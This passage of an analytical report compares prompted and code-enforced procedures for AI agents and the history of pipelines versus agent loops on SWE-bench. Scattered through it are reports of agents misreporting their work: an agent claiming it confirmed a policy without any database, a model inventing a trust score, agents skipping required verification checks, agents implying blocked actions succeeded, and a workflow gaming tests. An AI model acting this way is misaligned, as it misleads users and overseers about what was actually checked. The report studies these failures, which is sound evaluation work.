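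Users also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. New users let Claude act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving steps in advance to watching and stepping in. Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. That would be further evidence that common practice is a poor guide to performance, but Anthropic sells the agent and concedes that its turn lengths are not directly comparable with outside tests of what the models can do.

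Even with coding agents, people do much of the planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each user instruction led to around ten actions by Claude.

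As in C01, a person decides the larger steps and the model decides the smaller ones. But the programmer decides during the task, after seeing what the last step produced, whereas C01's developers decided before the first patient's request arrived. She therefore doesn't need to foresee problems like the closed card, though she has to be present when they occur. The figures exclude sessions that ran without a person, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. The model presumably makes more of the plan in those sessions.

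Users who knew more about the task also got better results. Sessions with apparent novices ended in verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time. For users of intermediate skill or above, the rate was 28% to 33%, after adjusting for the kind and value of the work. Part of this gap may come from the method. Models rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, so a smooth session could make its user look more expert.

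## Is it enough to tell the model the procedure, or must code enforce it?

Zafin enforces its procedures because its customers are banks, which answer to auditors. Many other developers can choose whether to enforce a procedure, and several experiments from 2026 measure how enforcement affects scores. Each gives the same model the same procedure twice, once as text in its prompt and once through code that controls its steps. People supplied the steps in both cases, so the difference in scores reflects enforcement rather than human authorship.

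### Three customer-service procedures

Dennis and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulated conversations about booking travel, fixing problems with Zoom video calls and processing insurance claims. The travel and Zoom procedures have 14 nodes each when drawn as graphs, and the insurance procedure has 55. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the agent, and Claude Sonnet also played the customers, whose circumstances and temperaments were set in advance. For each procedure, they ran 200 conversations with the procedure in the agent's prompt and 200 with code enforcing it.

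The prompted agent's standing instructions contained every node, branch and condition of the procedure. Even the insurance procedure took up only about 4,000 tokens. The enforced agent ran on LangGraph, which inserted one node's instructions at a time and made an extra model call, the routing call, at each fork. The model could see the conversation so far but not the later parts of the procedure. One fork in the travel procedure, for a customer who has just seen some holiday options, has six branches: she might pick one, ask for changes, ask a question, revise her requirements, give up or need a human.

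A Claude judge then rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on five criteria, without being told which system had produced it. For task success, it had to assess whether the agent had followed the procedure through to one of its end points. Dennis and colleagues counted a score of 3 or less as a failure.

| Procedure | Failures, prompted | Failures, enforced | Cost per conversation, prompted | Cost per conversation, enforced |
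|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel (14 nodes) | 11.5% | 24% | $0.103 | $0.077 |
| Zoom (14 nodes) | 0.5% | 9% | $0.076 | $0.054 |
| Insurance (55 nodes) | 5% | 17% | $0.223 | $0.174 |

Enforcing the procedure in code raised the failure rate by 8.5 to 12.5 percentage points. Prompting cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much per conversation because every call included the whole procedure. But prompting needed fewer calls, about 10 per insurance conversation compared with 17, because it made no routing calls and its conversations were shorter.

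Dennis and colleagues blame many of the failures on routing errors. The routing call can misread the conversation and take the wrong branch. Two branches can also fit the same message, as when a traveller picks a hotel and asks about parking in one sentence. In one of their insurance examples, a driver who had hit a deer described the accident and asked how long his claim would take. The software then moved to a node about coverage, where the agent asked him for details he had already given, and the claim never reached a settlement.

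Dennis and colleagues' other examples are less convincing. In the Zoom pair, both agents suggest checking whether the browser may use the microphone. The prompted agent's customer finds that it may not, and they solve the problem within a few turns. The enforced agent's customer replies that the browser already has permission, yet Dennis and colleagues fault that agent for never identifying the permission as the cause. In the travel pair, the enforced agent's customer calls €2,600 the total for four people and later insists that it was the budget per person. Dennis and colleagues attribute the misunderstanding to the orchestrator. Chance variation in the simulated customers' replies should mostly average out over 200 conversations, so it doesn't undermine the failure rates, but these two examples are weak evidence about what caused the failures.

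A Claude judge might also give higher scores to text that Claude wrote without constraints. To test this, Dennis and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score all 1,200 conversations again. Of the 15 comparisons (five criteria for each of three procedures), 11 still significantly favoured prompting and none favoured enforcement. The prompted agent's lead in naturalness almost disappeared. Its lead in task success shrank from 0.35 to 0.20 points in travel and from 0.36 to 0.17 in insurance. The failure rates in the table are based on Claude's scores, so the gap between the two systems would probably be smaller with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

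### Procedures with answers that a program can check

The agents in these conversations had no external tools. In the deer conversation, the prompted agent told the driver it had confirmed his policy, although it had no policy database to check. The judge still gave it full marks for task success. An evaluation can only establish whether an agent carried out a step, or just talked as if it had, if the agent has tools and their use is recorded.

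SOP-Bench, a benchmark from Amazon, tests agents on standard operating procedures, the written instructions that organisations give their staff for routine work. Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) described its first version, which had 1,811 tasks in ten domains. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 48% of them in a ReAct loop and 27% in a simpler loop that called tools without written reasoning. The model sometimes skipped steps, and when a tool for scoring a user's trustworthiness failed, it made up a score between 0 and 100.

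The current version of *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) has 2,411 tasks in 12 domains, including patient intake, aircraft inspection and fraud detection. Industry experts drafted the procedures, a model refined them and generated the tools and data, and the experts checked its output. The tools are mock-ups that return prepared answers, and each task has a known correct outcome.

Both of the benchmark's own agents receive the procedure as text, so their scores measure performance with prompted procedures. Claude 4 Opus in a ReAct loop had the best average, at 72%. The best score in each domain ranged from 100% on patient intake to 58% on Know Your Business, in which the agent verifies a company's identity for a financial firm. Changes to the benchmark or the agents must explain part of the improvement since 2025, because the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet now scores higher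 than it did then, averaging about 65% with either agent.

### Releasing one step at a time

In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) used SOP-Bench to compare telling a model the procedure with enforcing it in code. They ran 15,475 trials across 13 of the benchmark's domains with four open-weight models. Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 5 are large, while Ministral 3 8B is small enough to run cheaply. Schabert works for Amazon Web Services, and Amazon built the benchmark.

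In the prompted condition, the model received the full procedure at the start. In the enforced condition, it called a tool that returned only the current step. The model carried out that step, reported what it had done and received the next one. If the procedure branched, the step included the conditions for each branch, and the model applied them itself without an extra model call to choose.

Schabert and Peters measured process adherence from the record of tool calls. A run counted as adherent if the model called at least half of the expected tools. Grounded success is the share of all runs that were both adherent and correct, while raw accuracy counts every correct answer.

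This test is lenient. The refund shop's procedure needs four tools to verify the customer, look up the order, issue the refund and send a confirmation. An agent that skipped the identity check and the confirmation would still pass, because it called two of the four. The test also doesn't check the order of the calls or their arguments.

| Model | Adherence, prompted | Adherence, enforced | Grounded success, prompted | Grounded success, enforced | Change in raw accuracy |
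|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | 61.0% | 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | 78.6% | 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | 84.8% | 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | 85.5% | 83.8% | −3.8 points |

These figures cover 12 domains and exclude one that branches widely, where Schabert and Peters could not measure adherence reliably. Enforcement raised the small model's grounded success by 6.5 points. Its raw accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, which is within the margin of error, so most of the gain came from answers that were already right but were now supported by tool calls. All three larger models lost raw accuracy. In this experiment, the effect of enforcement therefore depended on the strength of the model.

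The effect of enforcement depends even more on the procedure. In detecting falsified web traffic, enforcement raised grounded success by an average of 40 points across the four models, and Ministral's rose from 6% to 64%. Prompted models had often failed to follow that procedure at all. In video classification, where the procedure branches heavily, enforcement lowered average grounded success by 22 points. Schabert and Peters attribute the loss to the model's inability to look ahead, since an early choice can depend on what a later step will need.

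In a side experiment with DeepSeek, the wording of the procedure mattered more than its enforcement. Schabert and Peters rewrote every procedure to state which instructions were mandatory, name the exact tool for each step, and spell out thresholds and exceptions. With the procedure still supplied only as text, the rewrite raised DeepSeek's raw accuracy from 61% to 83%. Enforcing the rewritten procedure lowered that accuracy to 78%. A developer with a vague procedure and a limited budget would probably gain more from rewriting it than from building a system to enforce it.

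However, rewriting the rules more precisely also made it easier for the model to infer the answer without calling the tools. The share of DeepSeek's correct answers that came from runs that failed the adherence test rose from 0.3% to 5.1%.

### Correct answers that skip the procedure

The problem is worst in Know Your Business. Each model attempted 90 tasks in each condition, and the table shows all correct answers and, separately, those that failed the adherence test.

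| Model | Correct, prompted | Of these, skipped the procedure | Correct, enforced | Of these, skipped the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 22 | 39 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 36 | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 34 | 54 | 0 |

When the prompt told models to follow the procedure, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that called fewer than half of the prescribed verification tools. Schabert and Peters describe these as answers for which the model ran none of the tools, but their measure also includes runs that called some of them.

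Enforcement lowered every model's raw accuracy in this domain, but it raised grounded success, the number of correct answers backed by tool calls, for three of the four. Kimi's count rose from 37 to 54. DeepSeek's fell from 37 to 35, so enforcement eliminated its 36 shortcuts without producing any more properly checked answers. Under prompting, DeepSeek gave 73 correct answers (81%), far above the best score of 58% that Nandi and colleagues reported for this domain, though on a somewhat different set of tasks. Only 41% of its runs both reached the correct answer and followed the procedure.

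Whether a correct answer reached without following the procedure counts as a failure depends on what the steps are for. A bank checks a company's identity because the application form may be false. A model that infers the answer from the form will be right about most honest applicants, but the check is there to catch dishonest ones, who control what the form says. In the refund shop, an agent that refunds the lamp to its real buyer without checking their identity reaches the correct outcome, but it would have refunded a thief too.

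Regulated work can require a record of the check in its own right, as Daya and colleagues argued for banks, so grounded success is the right measure there. Raw accuracy is the right measure for a shop that uses a model to sort incoming emails by topic, because a correct label is just as useful without the prescribed lookup, and skipping the lookup saves money.

A domain that Schabert and Peters excluded from the main results shows why neither measure is sufficient alone. Its barcode-checking tool was faulty and contradicted the official answers in 41% of cases. When code enforced the procedure, DeepSeek called the tool as instructed and got 45% of the tasks right. When the procedure was only in the prompt, DeepSeek got 57% right by reading a field in the task data instead of relying on the tool. This shortcut produced better answers, but it also hid a fault that the developers of a real system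 would want to know about.

The gains in adherence are less certain than they appear in the first results table. If a run must call every expected tool to pass, enforcement lowers adherence from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. Schabert and Peters caution that SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools each task requires, so these figures depend on how the list is inferred. They consider the reduction in skipped procedures robust for Ministral, where it held under every definition they tried, but not for the larger models. The server also releases the next step when the model reports that the current one is done, without verifying that the model followed the instruction.

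The preparation may also have favoured enforcement. Schabert and Peters used records from enforced pilot runs to correct faults in the procedures, but made no equivalent effort for the prompted version. The pilots also drew on the same tasks as the final evaluation. In the customer-service domain, one correction reduced the enforced version's deficit in the pilot from 14 points to 4. Without this work, larger models might have lost more accuracy under enforcement.

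### Why the two studies find losses of different sizes

In both studies, enforcement lowers task success for capable models. The loss is 8.5 to 12.5 points in the experiment by Dennis and colleagues and 2.5 to 4.7 points in raw accuracy in the one by Schabert and Peters. Some difference between these figures is expected because the models and tasks differ, but two differences in design probably matter too.

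One difference between the studies is how they defined success. Dennis and colleagues relied on a judge reading a transcript, which rewards a smooth conversation that reaches an end point. The judge could not tell whether the agent had completed a check or only claimed to. Schabert and Peters compared each answer with a known result and could also look for the tool calls behind it. When they required those calls, the change for the larger models ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 0.4, and only GLM's loss was clearly distinguishable from chance. Even that loss becomes a gain of 0.8 points if every domain counts equally. A similar requirement might have narrowed the gap in the customer-service experiment, where the prompted agent had no tools to skip.

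The other difference is how the enforcing code works. LangGraph makes an extra call at each fork, which created a type of error that the prompted agent could not make in the same way. The insurance procedure has six forks and allows loops, so a conversation may pass through many routing decisions, and one bad decision can spoil the rest. Schabert and Peters's step server makes no routing calls, and its losses come mainly from procedures in which the model needed to see further ahead.

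Enforcing the procedure in code cost less than prompting in the customer-service experiment, but 2.1 to 2.9 times as much on SOP-Bench. In the SOP-Bench runs, every prompt included the model's growing record of earlier steps, and the researchers did not use caching, which reduces the charge for repeated text.

Both systems enforce the order of steps and also hide the rest of the procedure from the model, so neither study can separate the loss caused by the fixed order from the loss caused by seeing only part of the procedure. Schabert and Peters acknowledge this and suggest a test in which the model sees one step at a time but can request any step. They also gave the model in the enforced system extra instructions that the prompted model did not receive, such as treating an empty tool result as a success.

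### Enforcing the rules without hiding the procedure

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested a form of enforcement that keeps the whole procedure visible to the agent. Their agent manages a purchasing project with steps such as requesting quotes and selecting a vendor. The user asks for steps out of order, cancels one midway and mentions finished steps again without wanting them repeated. A run succeeds only if the agent performs every step it should and no others, and repeats a step only when the user tells it to.

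The agent always had the full plan and conversation. What varied was how it learned which steps were finished, blocked or cancelled:

- With the transcript alone, it had to work this out from the conversation.
- With a checklist, it also saw an accurate list of every step's status at each turn.
- With directives, software identified the step in the user's request and told the agent whether to carry it out.
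- With a gate, the agent received the same directives, and code refused any action that broke the rules.

Qwen3-235B, a large open model, succeeded in 38% of ten-step projects with the transcript, 55% with the checklist, 84% with directives and 98% with the gate. When the model reasoned before each reply, the figures were 80%, 80%, 88% and 95%, and the difference between directives and the gate was no longer statistically reliable.

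The gate's 98% is weak evidence of the agent's ability, because Zhang and colleagues designed the task around mistakes that a gate can catch. They calculate that a program that attempted every request without any reasoning would succeed about 99% of the time behind the gate. The 84% for directives is more useful, because the agent could ignore them. Telling the model each requirement when it applied gave most of the benefit without any enforcement. Dennis and colleagues did not test this, because their prompted agent received its instructions only once, at the start.

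The gate also helped on τ²-bench, a test that Zhang and colleagues had not designed. They built a gate from the written policy in the test's airline section, and it raised Qwen3-235B's success rate there from 39% to 54%. The margin of error on that gain is wide, from 4 to 26 percentage points. The same gate made no difference to a smaller Qwen model because that model rarely attempted forbidden changes.

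Enforcing the procedure in code hurt performance when the right action depended on interpreting ordinary language. On PM-Bench, an agent has to notice a cue in a text and act on an earlier intention. Qwen3-235B did best when it was given only a record of its outstanding intentions, succeeding 77% of the time, compared with 70% to 72% with gates that could refuse its choices. For the smaller model, a gate that enforced the software's interpretation of each cue lowered success to 55%, from 63% with no help. In an average run, this gate refused about 22 of the agent's choices, 17 of which were correct.

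A further test of the purchasing agent may help explain the routing failures that Dennis and colleagues found, because it shows that a small error rate can make many long conversations fail. A model call matched each request to a step, much like LangGraph's routing call. When another model reworded the users' requests, the accuracy of this matching fell from 100% to just under 98%. Over a 44-turn conversation, that drop reduced success from 100% to 78% with the gate and from 92% to 58% with directives. The agents with only a transcript or a checklist did not get significantly worse.

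Developers can also enforce a procedure by checking for missed steps instead of controlling each one. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a separate verifier that monitors the conversation and flags required steps the agent has missed, so the agent can complete them. In the refund shop, the agent could cover topics with the customer in any order, and the verifier could flag the identity check if the agent had skipped it.

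In any design, the software needs to notify the agent immediately when code blocks an action. In one set of runs by Zhang and colleagues, the gate refused 86 actions by the smaller Qwen model, and in 70 of those cases the agent's reply read as though the work was done. When the software notified the agent in the same turn, none of the 89 refusals led to such a reply. Without that notice, the refund shop's code might correctly block a payment while the agent tells the customer that her money is on its way.

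## What happened to fixed pipelines in automated software repair?

The experiments on enforced procedures each cover a few models at one point in time. Software repair has a longer record, because developers have been submitting both hand-built workflows and model-planned agents to the same public benchmark, SWE-bench, since late 2023, while the underlying models improved.

SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a GitHub issue, which is a bug report or feature request, that the project's developers later resolved. The system under test gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must produce a patch, a set of changes to that code. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the system does not have access to. The first set fails on the old code and passes with the developers' fix. The second passes both before and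 after the fix, so a failure there means the patch has broken something else. A patch counts only if it passes both sets.

Most published scores come from one of two subsets. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks, mostly bug fixes, which the benchmark's makers chose to be easier. SWE-bench Verified has 500. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks for it, three to a task. OpenAI dropped any task in which a reviewer found a serious fault in the description or the tests, which removed 68% of them. Most of the 500 tasks are short. The reviewers estimated that 196 would take an experienced developer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

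Because nobody can tell in advance which files need to change, SWE-bench should favour workflows less than most benchmarks do.

### Agentless and the agents of 2024

In early 2024, most teams working on SWE-bench gave a model tools for searching, editing and running code, and let it work in a loop. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether all this autonomy was necessary. They built a pipeline in which the model never chooses the next step. Like the refund shop's fixed chain, it uses the model to fill in the result of each step:

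1. The model reads the issue and a tree of the project's file and folder names, without any code, and lists the files most likely to need changes. A separate search compares the issue's wording with the code itself. The pipeline combines the two lists and keeps three files.
2. For those files, the model sees only the headers of the classes and functions, and it picks the relevant ones.
3. The model reads the full code of those parts and names the places to edit. The pipeline runs this step four times, which gives four sets of locations.
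4. For each set, the model sees the code around the locations and writes ten patches, 40 in all.
5. The model writes 40 versions of a test that should reproduce the bug. The pipeline runs them on the unrepaired code, discards those that don't show the bug, and keeps the most common of the rest.
6. The pipeline runs the project's existing tests on every patch and keeps the patches that break the fewest. It then discards patches that fail the new test, unless they all do, and submits the one that occurs most often among those left.

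The pipeline loses some of the correct locations at each step. In 82% of the Lite tasks, the first step kept every file that the developers had changed. The second step kept the right classes and functions in 58%, and each set of locations from the third step was complete in about half. The model cannot go back to the file list if the code it reads later looks wrong.

The final selection recovers part of this loss. When Xia and colleagues chose among the 40 patches by vote alone, the pipeline solved 77 of the 300 tasks. Adding the existing tests raised this to 81, and adding the new test written by the model raised it to 96. A perfect choice from the same patches would have solved 126. The model's tests were often poor. The pipeline found a test that seemed to reproduce the bug in 213 tasks, but only 94 of those tests passed on the developers' own fix.

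The first version, from July 2024, solved 27.3% of Lite. A revised version later that year solved 32.0% with GPT-4o, then the best result among systems with public code, at $0.70 per issue. Xia and colleagues called all the competing systems agents, but many of those also had human-written steps. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) later classified the entries by who wrote the main steps, and the last column of the table follows that classification. The scores are historical, since newer models have replaced every model listed.

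| System (2024) | Model | Solved on Lite | Cost per issue | Main steps set by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 32.0% | $0.70 | Developer |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 | GPT-4o | 30.7% | Not reported | Developer |
| OpenDevin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | $1.14 | Model |
| Moatless | GPT-4o | 24.7% | $0.14 | Developer |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | $1.62 | Model |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | 18.3% | $2.53 | Model |

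SWE-agent is a ReAct loop with commands for searching and editing files. When both systems used GPT-4o, Agentless's human-written steps gave it a lead of almost 14 points over SWE-agent, at less than a third of the cost. The 40 patches don't explain all of that lead, because Agentless still solved 80 tasks to SWE-agent's 55 with only one patch for each of its four sets of locations.

Xia and colleagues blame the agents' results on the models of the time. The models misused tools, lost direction when they had many possible actions, and could not discard misleading information, so one wrong step affected every later step.

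Eight commercial systems with unpublished code scored higher than Agentless on Lite. The highest score was 43%, from CodeStory Aide, which used both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Martinez and Franch class CodeStory Aide among the systems whose agents worked out their own steps. The commercial systems did best relative to Agentless when the issue gave no clue to where the bug was, which is where a model that can keep searching should have an advantage.

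OpenAI also used Agentless when it released Verified in August 2024. It ran GPT-4o in several open-source scaffolds, and Agentless scored highest, at 33.2%. OpenAI ran each scaffold once with default or documented settings, so nobody had tuned one scaffold more than another for this test. The revised Agentless later reached 38.8% on Verified with GPT-4o, compared with 23.2% for SWE-agent.

### The turn towards agent loops

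In October 2024, Anthropic submitted a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to SWE-bench Verified in a deliberately minimal loop, in which the model had a few tools and chose each step itself. It solved 49.0% of the issues. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model solved 50.8% in an Agentless-style pipeline. The pipeline's lead had therefore shrunk from 14 points with GPT-4o to about 2, even though it wrote 40 patches and 40 tests per issue while the loop had a single attempt.

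Three months later the order reversed. In the system card for o3-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported that this small reasoning model solved 39% of 477 tasks from Verified with Agentless, and 61% of the same tasks with an internal scaffold that let it edit files and debug repeatedly.

Taken at face value, the performance cost was now plus 22 points. The two runs differed in several ways, though:

- The model was not quite identical. OpenAI tested the launched version with Agentless and a slightly different, non-final version with the tools.
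- The scoring rules differed in Agentless's favour. Agentless had five tries per task, and OpenAI ignored tries without a valid patch unless all five failed. With the tools, it averaged four tries.
- OpenAI averaged over Agentless's patches instead of choosing one by running tests, which had been worth 19 tasks in the original study.
- OpenAI had designed the tool scaffold itself but took Agentless from its public release.

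The missing selection step probably matters most. Yang and colleagues list a score of 49.3% for o3-mini on high reasoning in a pipeline with the usual 40 patches and 40 tests. The tool scaffold scores about 12 points higher than that, although the reasoning settings and the set of tasks may not match.

Some of the remaining gap may come from the tools. The internal scaffold let the model debug its work as it went along. In Agentless, the model writes a patch without seeing what happens when it runs, and the tests only decide which patch to submit. A developer could build a workflow that returns test results to the model in a fixed loop, so the o3-mini result does not show that every workflow would trail by this much. But the best open-source scaffold for GPT-4o in August 2024 was a poor choice for o3-mini, another OpenAI model, five months later.

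The choice of scaffold can also mislead people who compare models. OpenAI's larger o1 model solved 48% with Agentless, 9 points more than o3-mini. The system card gives no score for o1 with the tools, so it can't show whether o1 would have kept that lead.

### Training on the pipeline, then leaving it

Kimi-Dev, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and several universities, put the pipeline to a new use in training. Yang and colleagues argue that fixed steps are a good way to train a model even if it will later choose its own. A long agent run gives only one training signal, success or failure at the end, so it is hard to work out which of dozens of actions led to the result. In a pipeline, each step is a short problem with its own check.

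A 72-billion-parameter model was trained in two roles. As a bug fixer, it finds the relevant files and writes a patch. As a test writer, it finds the relevant test files and writes a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. The model was first trained on about 150 billion tokens of code changes and related data. Reinforcement learning was then applied to the editing step alone, with a reward only when the patch or test worked when run.

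At test time, the model writes 40 patches and 40 tests, and software runs every patch against every test that fails on the original code. Each patch i gets a score

S = (failing tests it fixes / all failing tests) + (passing tests it preserves / all passing tests),

with the counts summed over all the test files the model wrote. The pipeline submits the patch with the highest score. This solved 60.4% of Verified, the best result that Yang and colleagues list for an Agentless-style pipeline.

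They then fine-tuned the model on 5,016 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the SWE-agent loop. The fine-tuned model solved 48.6% in that loop, with a single attempt of up to 100 turns.

Most or all of the pipeline's apparent lead of almost 12 points comes from sampling multiple patches and tests. With one patch and one test, it solved 48.0% of tasks, about the same as the loop. The loop does better when hidden tests select the best attempt. At least one of its ten attempts succeeded on 74.0% of tasks, while the pipeline needed 30 attempts to reach 73.8%. Developers don't have the hidden tests, so these two figures measure how often the attempts include a correct patch, not how often a system would find it. The loop's model had also received extra training, so the comparison is between two versions of Kimi-Dev.

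Training in the pipeline carried over to the agent loop. Yang and colleagues adapted four versions of the model to the loop, ranging from the base model, with no pipeline training, to a version that had completed all of it. The fully trained version matched the base model's best score with about one forty-eighth as much data from agent runs. It also kept solving more tasks past 70 turns, while the base model had mostly stopped improving at around 50.

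This result complicates the idea that training favours agents, because Kimi-Dev's skills in finding files, editing code and writing tests were useful in both fixed pipelines and agents. The steps into which the developer had divided the task were still used for training, but the model no longer had to follow them when repairing software.

### What 178 leaderboard entries show

The result of a single comparison depends on which systems someone chose to compare. Martinez and Franch examined every entry on the two public leaderboards up to 17 July 2025, 79 on Lite and 99 on Verified, from 80 distinct approaches. They read papers, blog posts and code to work out how each system was built. They then sorted the entries by whether humans had authored the workflow and how much freedom the system had to choose its path, which are close to the two questions that separate the five refund systems.

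In "fixed execution", the main steps run in a set order, though an agent may work freely inside a step. In "scaffolded execution", humans define the stages and the allowed moves between them, and the model makes decisions within and across the stages. In an "emergent" workflow, the model works out the steps as it goes. The table shows their results for Verified.

| Who sets the steps, and how | Agents | Entries | Median solved | Best |
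|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, fixed | None | 14 | 24.7% | 50.8% |
| Human, fixed | One | 4 | 53.7% | 68.2% |
| Human, fixed | Several | 5 | 63.4% | 75.2% |
| Human, scaffolded | One | 10 | 56.0% | 70.8% |
| Human, scaffolded | Several | 15 | 40.6% | 74.4% |
| Emergent | One | 31 | 54.2% | 73.2% |
| Emergent | Several | 4 | 54.5% | 62.2% |
| Not enough information | – | 16 | 43.9% | 66.4% |

Martinez and Franch conclude that no single architecture consistently achieved the best results. The top entries from three quite different classes are within 2 percentage points of each other (ten of 500 tasks). The best entry, from ByteDance's TRAE, followed a sequence of steps written by people, with agents inside the steps, and combined four models. Anthropic's entry scored 73.2% with one model, Claude 4 Opus, in a minimal loop.

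Pipelines with no agent in any step, the class that includes Agentless, did worst. They scored significantly lower than three of the other classes on SWE-bench Verified, but the differences between classes on SWE-bench Lite fell just short of statistical significance.

Fixed pipelines trail on Verified partly because their entries are older. They include the benchmark creators' initial baselines, which retrieved some files, asked a model for a patch and solved at most 7% of the tasks. The best entry, a later version of Agentless, solved 50.8%, the same score that Yang and colleagues list for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their pipeline results. The top entries in the three highest-scoring classes all used Claude 4 models. Yang and colleagues list no pipeline scores for Claude 4 or GPT-5, so the leaderboards don't show how far a pure pipeline would trail with those models.

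The medians are a weak guide for a similar reason, since each class mixes old and new models. Some teams also entered the same system several times with different models, entrants chose what to submit, and five entries are too few for a reliable median. The maximum in each class better shows what a design can do with a good model and a determined team, but it depends on how many teams tried and how much they spent.

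The entries do show a shift away from fixed pipelines, both to agents that plan their own workflows and to human-authored workflows that give agents more to do. Humans had authored the workflow in 57 of the 69 Lite entries that Martinez and Franch could classify, but in only 48 of 83 on Verified, the leaderboard that attracted most of the later submissions. Single agents with emergent workflows rose from 10 entries on Lite to 31 on Verified. Most of the Verified systems with human-authored workflows also had agents inside their steps, much like the insurance system C01.

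Scaffolds with similar totals can solve different issues. *ReCreate* reanalyzes five scaffolds that all used GPT-4o on 300 issues. Together they solved 184, while the best one alone solved 147, so picking the right scaffold for each issue in advance would solve 37 more with the same model. The absolute numbers warrant some caution because the best scaffold's rate is 49%, and no entry that used only GPT-4o had passed 40% on either leaderboard by July 2025.

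Overlap figures of this kind also exaggerate the value of using different scaffolds. Five runs of a single scaffold would together solve more issues than any one run, because results vary between runs. Kimi-Dev in its agent loop rose from 48.6% on one attempt to 74.0% on the best of ten with the same scaffold. To show that the designs complement each other, an analysis would have to compare five different scaffolds with five runs of the best one.

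### Workflows after the turn

By 2025, a model-planned loop was the usual setup for testing a new model on software repair. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reported scores from agent frameworks for their main models, and Anthropic kept its framework minimal to give the model as much control over the work as possible. Researchers who build workflows now have to show an improvement over such a loop.

Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025), in *TDFlow*, changed the task. They gave every system the human-written tests that SWE-bench normally hides and asked it to make them pass. This setup follows test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests first and then write code until the tests pass.

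TDFlow runs its steps in a fixed order, with an agent inside each step. One agent, which can only read files, explores the code and proposes a patch for the whole project. If the patch doesn't fit the code it is meant to change, another agent repairs it. TDFlow's software then applies the patch and runs the tests. For each test that still fails, a separate agent investigates with a debugger and writes a report. The first agent reads the reports and proposes a new patch from the original code, and the cycle repeats until the tests pass or the workflow reaches its limit.

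All the systems in the comparison used GPT-4.1 on Lite:

| System | Solved with the tests provided | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|
| TDFlow | 88.8% | $1.51 |
| Agentless | 61.0% | $0.53 |
| SWE-agent | 49.0% | $0.89 |
| ExpeRepair | 48.6% | $0.84 |
| OpenHands | 47.8% | $1.32 |

Even Agentless beat the two model-planned agents in this comparison, SWE-agent and OpenHands, at a lower cost. Han and colleagues suggest that it did so because it generated 40 patches and the real tests could now be used to choose among them. The new setup removed what had been Agentless's weakest step, writing a reliable test.

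The comparison favours TDFlow because Han and colleagues designed it for this task, while the other systems ran with default settings and small modifications. TDFlow also enforces the cycle of patching and testing, whereas SWE-agent and OpenHands received the names of the failing tests and had to decide when to run them and when to stop. Code that made those agents continue until the tests passed might have closed some of the gap. The team read all 800 of TDFlow's runs with human-written tests on Lite and Verified, found seven in which it had gamed the tests, and counted those as failures, so cheating does not explain the result.

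TDFlow's advantage depends on those tests. Han and colleagues report that, on Verified, it solved 94.3% with human-written tests and GPT-5 as its main model, but between 68% and 70% when it had to write its own tests using Claude 4 Sonnet. Yang and colleagues list GPT-5 at 74.9% in OpenAI's agent framework, without the hidden tests. On the ordinary task, which doesn't supply those tests, the workflow appears to have trailed the agent by 5 to 7 points, though the two teams ran their evaluations separately.

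A company that already writes tests before code could use a workflow like TDFlow without losing anything. But the people who write the tests do part of the repair work, since they decide what counts as a solution before the model starts.

A later system, *XFlow*, scored 79.8% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while a plain loop with the same model scored 77.4%. On 500 tasks, the 2.4-point difference would be 12 tasks, which chance could easily produce in a single run. The result is better evidence that a workflow can match a plain loop with a current model than that it can beat one.

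### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites faulty tests and contamination. Both problems affect how much the later comparisons between workflows and agents can show.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. In one such task, a program that draws diagrams of code has to be changed to read Python's type hints, and the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. A patch that makes the change but gives the function another name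 fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't describe.

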